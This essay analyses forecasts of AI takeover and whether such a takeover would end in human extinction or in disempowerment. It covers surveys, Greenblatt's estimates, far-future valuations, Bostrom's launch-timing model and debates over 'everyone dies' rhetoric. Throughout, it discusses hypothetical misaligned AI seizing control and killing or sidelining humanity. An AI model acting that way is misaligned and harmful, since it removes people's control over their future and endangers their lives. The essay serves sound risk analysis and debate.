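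Other surveys have since used the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a median answer of 40–60% beforehand. The attendees were self-selected, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models the first question that researchers had been asked. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have published, including earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

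Specialists in AI safety give higher figures. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Critics pointed out that the organisers had mostly invited people from one part of the field, and that anyone who works on these risks is likely to think them serious.

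The combined question leaves out important distinctions that respondents made in their comments. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if what humans would want on reflection still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around.

### Surveys that separate them

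*Quick polls on AGI doom* collected separate estimates for roughly these two endings on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, assuming that somebody builds AGI. The median was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life, which need not mean extinction, and also 15% for disempowerment without such a catastrophe. Only 12 people answered the first question, and later ones had as few as five responses, so the results are very weak evidence of wider opinion.

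The poll is more useful as evidence of what people mean by "doom". About 80% of the 21 people who answered a question on its meaning didn't count disempowerment as doom. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass death and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass death. That person's probability of doom is 15% if the word covers only mass death, and 75% if it also covers disempowerment.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report median estimates of 0.38% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), 3% among AI specialists, and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. These estimates leave out disempowerment, and they aren't conditional on takeover. A forecaster could have said 0.38% because they thought takeover was very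 unlikely, or because they thought a takeover would probably leave survivors. Subtracting the specialists' 3% from the 5% in the AI Impacts survey wouldn't give the chance of disempowerment, because the people, dates and questions were all different.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, found that experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. People could remain firmly in control after such an event, so this is not an estimate of how likely either ending is.

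Comparing any of these figures with Greenblatt's requires a probability of takeover. One commenter on the survey of safety leaders put it at 35% within ten years and mostly agreed with Greenblatt about how deadly it would be. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next decade that leads to extinction, and about an 18% chance of one that kills a given person. Someone else could reach the same 9% from a 10% chance of takeover and a 90% chance that a takeover would kill everyone.

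### How much the numbers are worth

No data determine the inputs to these estimates. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, and the most important input concerns the motives of minds that don't exist yet and of aliens nobody has met. A source in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) dismisses estimates of doom as "gut feeling". Greenblatt called his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. One of his readers wondered whether people would ever admit that they don't know enough to give a number.

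Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't show whose estimates of extinction risk are right. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had an answer by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, although they disagreed widely about extinction. Even if one group had done better, success on three-year questions might not carry over to an unprecedented event.

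The form of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the estimate was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. People whose answers change that much probably had no definite probability in mind.

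Greenblatt's figures are more useful than a bare guess because he shows how he calculated them, so others can replace the inputs they reject. If his other inputs stay the same, the chance of extinction after a takeover reaches 90% only if there is at most an 11% chance that the AI has any motive to keep people alive. It falls below 10% only if the AI is almost certain, at about 99%, to have such a motive. The evidence on what training produces is too mixed to justify that much confidence in either direction, and the prospects for trade are even more speculative. Greenblatt's 25% could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a figure in the broad middle is easier to defend than one near 0% or 100%.

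## Whether the difference between the endings matters

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that on typical views it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%. The difference is more than five billion lives. But he thinks that even a takeover that left people alive would take away their power and probably make the future much worse.

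### Counting the far future

Soares holds a similar view. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he said he hadn't thought much about what would most likely happen to people after a takeover, because it "doesn't much matter" compared with securing the reachable resources.

Suppose the value of a future is proportional to the resources that go towards things people care about, and that four billion galaxies are within reach, as Nesov estimates. A future under human control could then score four billion, compared with four if an AI takes over and leaves people four galaxies, and zero if it kills everyone. Sparing everyone would therefore preserve only a billionth of the value possible under human control. People might never get another chance at the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes a handover of control to AI as a key moment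 that could fix the distribution of power and values for the very long run.

The argument assumes that people would use the galaxies if they kept control. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 essay *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* thought that interstellar expansion would probably never be worthwhile. If so, whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. Greaves discusses whether to define one as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). A civilisation that could settle the galaxies but probably wouldn't has more potential to lose than expected value. Even so, a 1% chance of settling all of them is worth 40 million galaxies on average, so only extreme doubt would change the comparison.

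It is less clear that value is proportional to resources. Another of Nesov's readers pointed out that a future with only 1% of humanity's potential could still be unbelievably good. The reader suggested that a future might count as a catastrophe if it loses more than 99.999% of that potential or, alternatively, if it contains no more value than a trillion lives as happy as those of the happiest billion people in 2024.

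Keeping only four galaxies would be a catastrophe for people by the first threshold but not by the second. They would have lost 99.9999999% of what they could have had, which easily meets the first. But Bostrom's lower estimate for the whole accessible universe is 10³⁴ years of human life, so four galaxies could hold about 10²⁵ years, or 10²³ lives of a century each, which is a hundred billion times the second threshold.

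### Counting the people now alive

If what matters is the welfare of people who already exist, the two endings differ greatly. Extinction would kill them, while a comfortable but disempowered life might be longer and healthier than the one they have now, and humanity's loss of billions of galaxies would hardly affect them.

One of Nesov's readers argued that people judge the future against what they have today. The reader thought that failing to gain resources nobody yet has would be disappointing, but that it was absurd to put this in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. Nesov replied that humanity can count on a large share of the galaxies, because it is the only intelligent species known to be in a position to claim them. His reply shows that people would lose something real, but not that they should mind that loss as much as dying.

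Many people presumably care about both the people now alive and the far future. Suppose someone weighs the two equally and scores outcomes from 0 to 1. Extinction scores 0, a future where humans are powerless but comfortable and have four galaxies scores just over 0.5, and a good future under human control scores 1. For this person, losing control is about as bad as everyone then dying, so a takeover followed by extinction is about twice as bad as one that leaves everyone comfortable.

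Survival isn't always better than death. Greenblatt suggests that an AI might mistreat people to carry out a threat against someone who cared about them. He and Nesov both consider cruelty unlikely, but when comparing the endings, even a small chance of extreme suffering could outweigh a larger chance of a dull life.

### Successors that share human values

The scores above give no value to whatever an AI does with its own galaxies. Pressman, the writer who compared humanity's prospects with those of horses, disagrees with this. He distinguishes an AI that fills the universe with something meaningless, such as paperclips, from a successor species that learned from human culture and is close to humans in temperament. He says it would be an atrocity for such successors to kill everyone, but he would still value their future at 70% of what humans could have achieved. He admits that he chose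 this figure with a bias towards humans.

If he is right, extinction isn't always the worst ending for the far future. Successors who killed everyone could still achieve 70% of the possible value, while an AI that left people four galaxies and turned the rest into paperclips would preserve only a billionth of it. The extinction ending would still be far worse for everyone now alive.

Pressman makes his case with a choice between two buttons. The first pauses AI development for 30 years, which he thinks carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills 95% of people and permanently ends industrial civilisation. The second continues development, with a 10% chance that AI successors kill everyone and settle the universe. He would press the second, but would choose the pause if the AI were a paperclip maximiser.

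| Choice | Average share of people killed | Average share of future value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 14% | 15% |
| Carry on, with successors worth 70% | 10% | 3% |
| Carry on, with a paperclip maximiser | 10% | 10% |

On these numbers, carrying on is better than a pause even with the paperclip maximiser, so they don't support Pressman's exception. The 70% figure has more effect on how much risk someone should accept. Measured by future value, carrying on is better as long as the chance of a takeover is below 50% with his successors, or below 15% with a paperclip maximiser. But at 50%, carrying on would kill half of the people now alive, compared with 14% for the pause.

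Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from their book's online supplement, they argue that backing off from superintelligence is best both for people alive today and for the long-term future, including any non-human minds in it. Whether this answers Pressman depends on how dangerous a pause would be. If a pause carried a 2% risk of ending civilisation instead of 15%, it would be better on both counts, even if the successors were worth 70%.

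The 70% is also generous for an AI whose nature nobody knows yet. Pressman puts the chance that AI successors would be conscious at about 80%. If unconscious ones are worth nothing, the average falls to 56%, without accounting for whether they would care about each other. An AI that killed eight billion people for a little extra land would lack at least one thing most people value, although human conquerors have killed whole peoples and still cared about their own.

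One of Nesov's readers argued that an AI that left people the solar system couldn't have completely alien values, so it would probably do good things elsewhere too. This is plausible if the AI spares people because it cares about them. But it might spare them in return for a reward from aliens, or care about them only slightly and want paperclips everywhere else.

### A takeover or death from old age

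Greenblatt claims that the death toll should change few decisions. This is easier to accept for someone who cares mostly about the far future than for someone who cares only about people now alive and expects superintelligence to cure ageing if it goes well.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes that point of view, though he leaves open whether it is the right one. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching immediately increases average lifespan if the chance *x* that everyone dies satisfies

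(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. In a footnote, Bostrom says *x* can also be the average share of people killed. Since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, he adds, people who accept these assumptions could plausibly tolerate even a 100% chance of misalignment.

If safety research reduces the risk every year, it may be better to wait. Let *p*₀ be the share of people a launch today would kill on average, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. The best time to wait is

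*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that launching today leads to a takeover, and the risk falls by 10% a year, so that *r* is about 0.105:

| Average share a takeover would kill | *p*₀ | Best wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 12.5% | None |
| 50% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 90% | 45% | 8.4 years |

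If a takeover would kill 90% of people, waiting 8.4 years raises the average remaining lifespan from 770 years to about 930. If it would kill 25%, the same wait lowers the average from 1,225 years to about 1,080, because more people die of ordinary causes first. With these rates, waiting is worthwhile only if *p*₀ is above about 19%. The chance of a takeover therefore has to exceed 21% if takeovers kill 90% of people, but 75% if they kill 25%. Between those two levels, whether this person should wait at all depends on the death toll, so Greenblatt's claim fails here.

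The calculation assumes that people who survive a takeover also get 1,400 years. If the AI leaves them alive but gives them no new medicine, they have only their ordinary 40 years left. The best wait is then about 9.2 years if a takeover kills 25% of people and 9.3 years if it kills 90%. Someone hoping to escape old age would lose nearly everything whether the takeover killed them or left them with an ordinary lifespan. Whether survivors live comfortably and get the new medicine therefore matters more to that person than whether they survive without it.

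Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

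One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that average lifespans don't capture what is special about extinction. A 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same average as the certain death of 97% of people. The reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain deaths, because the survivors could have descendants. Yet most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Bostrom replied that his 97% threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that some people would object to certain deaths because the outcomes are so unequal. A careful decision-maker therefore needs both of Greenblatt's estimates, the chance of extinction and the average share killed.

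In practice, people rarely get to choose the launch date. Habryka argued online that the case for slowing AI down is much weaker for anyone who gives future people no weight. Another participant replied that even such a person should probably want to wait about ten years before anyone builds AI far beyond human ability, along with huge spending on safety, and put the chance that the world would come close to that at about 7%. If the reply is right, people who disagree about the death toll can still support the same next steps, because governments and companies would be doing too little by either standard.

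### Whether "everyone dies" is an honest warning

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman argued that the difference between the endings also matters for honest communication. Yudkowsky had been saying on podcasts that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Shulman argued that if death isn't nearly certain, saying it is would be "deceptive rhetoric" that could frighten them into supporting a cause whose advocates mainly fear something else. He compared it to climate activists falsely claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill every human. Because the claim was so useful for persuasion, he thought its advocates needed to check it as carefully as they would an inconvenient one.

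Christiano objected, more practically, that insisting death is 100% likely after an AI takeover rather than 50% adds little to the case for preventing one. A takeover is frightening enough if it has a substantial chance of killing billions of people, and it would be a grave and irreversible step even if nobody died. Insisting on certain death also starts arguments in which, he thinks, the people warning about AI look unreasonable.

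Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said it would be wrong to tell people that humanity will die if he meant that an AI would confine it to the solar system, but he considered that outcome unlikely. He expected people to die, even if an AI or aliens later ran copies of their minds. He compared that possibility to an afterlife, which most people say they believe in but don't mention when they warn friends about deadly dangers. He also doubted that most people, after reflection, would care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

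This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, and Shulman accepted that their remaining disagreement was about the facts. The comparison with an afterlife is weaker. Someone who warns a friend about a cliff can leave out heaven because the friend wants to know whether the fall would kill them, but the dispute about AI is over whether people would die in that ordinary sense.

Soares later conceded that not mentioning stored minds at all could be misleading, and he considered adding a footnote saying that an AI might run simulations of people after they die. Such a footnote would cover the exotic cases but omit Greenblatt and Christiano's view that people could well survive in their own bodies.

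Nesov has the opposite complaint, that talk of human survival can make a very bad forecast sound mild. The title of *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* refers to a "motte and bailey", in which someone makes an ambitious claim but retreats to a more modest one when challenged. Here the modest claim is that AI probably won't kill everyone, and the ambitious one is that humanity will probably keep its future. Nesov points out that a 20% chance of "doom" is compatible with a 90–98% chance of an existential catastrophe, if "doom" covers only the most extreme outcomes and "existential catastrophe" includes losing nearly all the resources humanity could have reached.

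Some readers blamed Bostrom's vocabulary. They thought "existential risk" should mean a risk to humanity's existence, just as an existential war is one that could destroy a country rather than limit its growth. One suggested that the term had already changed its meaning in general use, as Richard Dawkins's word "meme" did. Nesov answered that people with different expectations need words that mean the same thing to all of them. Pressman thinks the vagueness of "doom" also makes people who fear quite different things seem to agree. He had sometimes put his own probability of doom at 12% in private, but decided to stop giving a figure in public until he could explain what it covered.

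A writer can avoid both problems by separately estimating how likely a takeover is, how likely extinction is if one happens, and how likely people are to keep a large share of the future. Writing "everyone dies" is honest if the writer believes it and has considered the alternatives. A writer who thinks survival is fairly likely should say so and explain what the survivors would have lost.

### How the ending affects a story's argument

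A writer who ends a takeover story with extinction has to persuade readers of more than the takeover:

| Ending | What readers also have to believe | Objection they are likely to raise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | The AI has no motive to spare people, or one too weak to matter | Sparing them would take almost nothing |
| Survival without power | The AI keeps people alive but never shares control | It would have to care about them by just the right amount |
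| Comfortable irrelevance | The AI goes on looking after people well | This doesn't sound like a disaster |

Extinction is the easiest ending to care about, since readers don't need any view about distant galaxies to want their families to live. But sceptics can easily attack it. Someone who doubts that Consensus-1 would kill everyone for a little more land may dismiss all of *AI 2027*, although the earlier plot doesn't depend on the killing. Christiano's 2021 story avoids this problem by leaving open whether people die, but gives readers less to picture.

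Some readers will doubt that a story could end with people surviving without power, like the one who told Nesov that this ending meant "threading an incredibly fine needle". Others may find the ending plausible but too reassuring. In another online discussion, a participant complained about people who answer warnings of extinction by saying that the AI would only take almost everything and keep a small human population, as if that removed the concern. They pointed out that the wolves of 20,000 years ago wouldn't have chosen to become dogs.

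Comfortable endings frighten readers the least, so the writer has to make the most moral argument to get them to care about humanity's lost influence when nobody in the story is hungry, ill or afraid. Some readers of *Friendship Is Optimal*, for example, wanted to live in its world.
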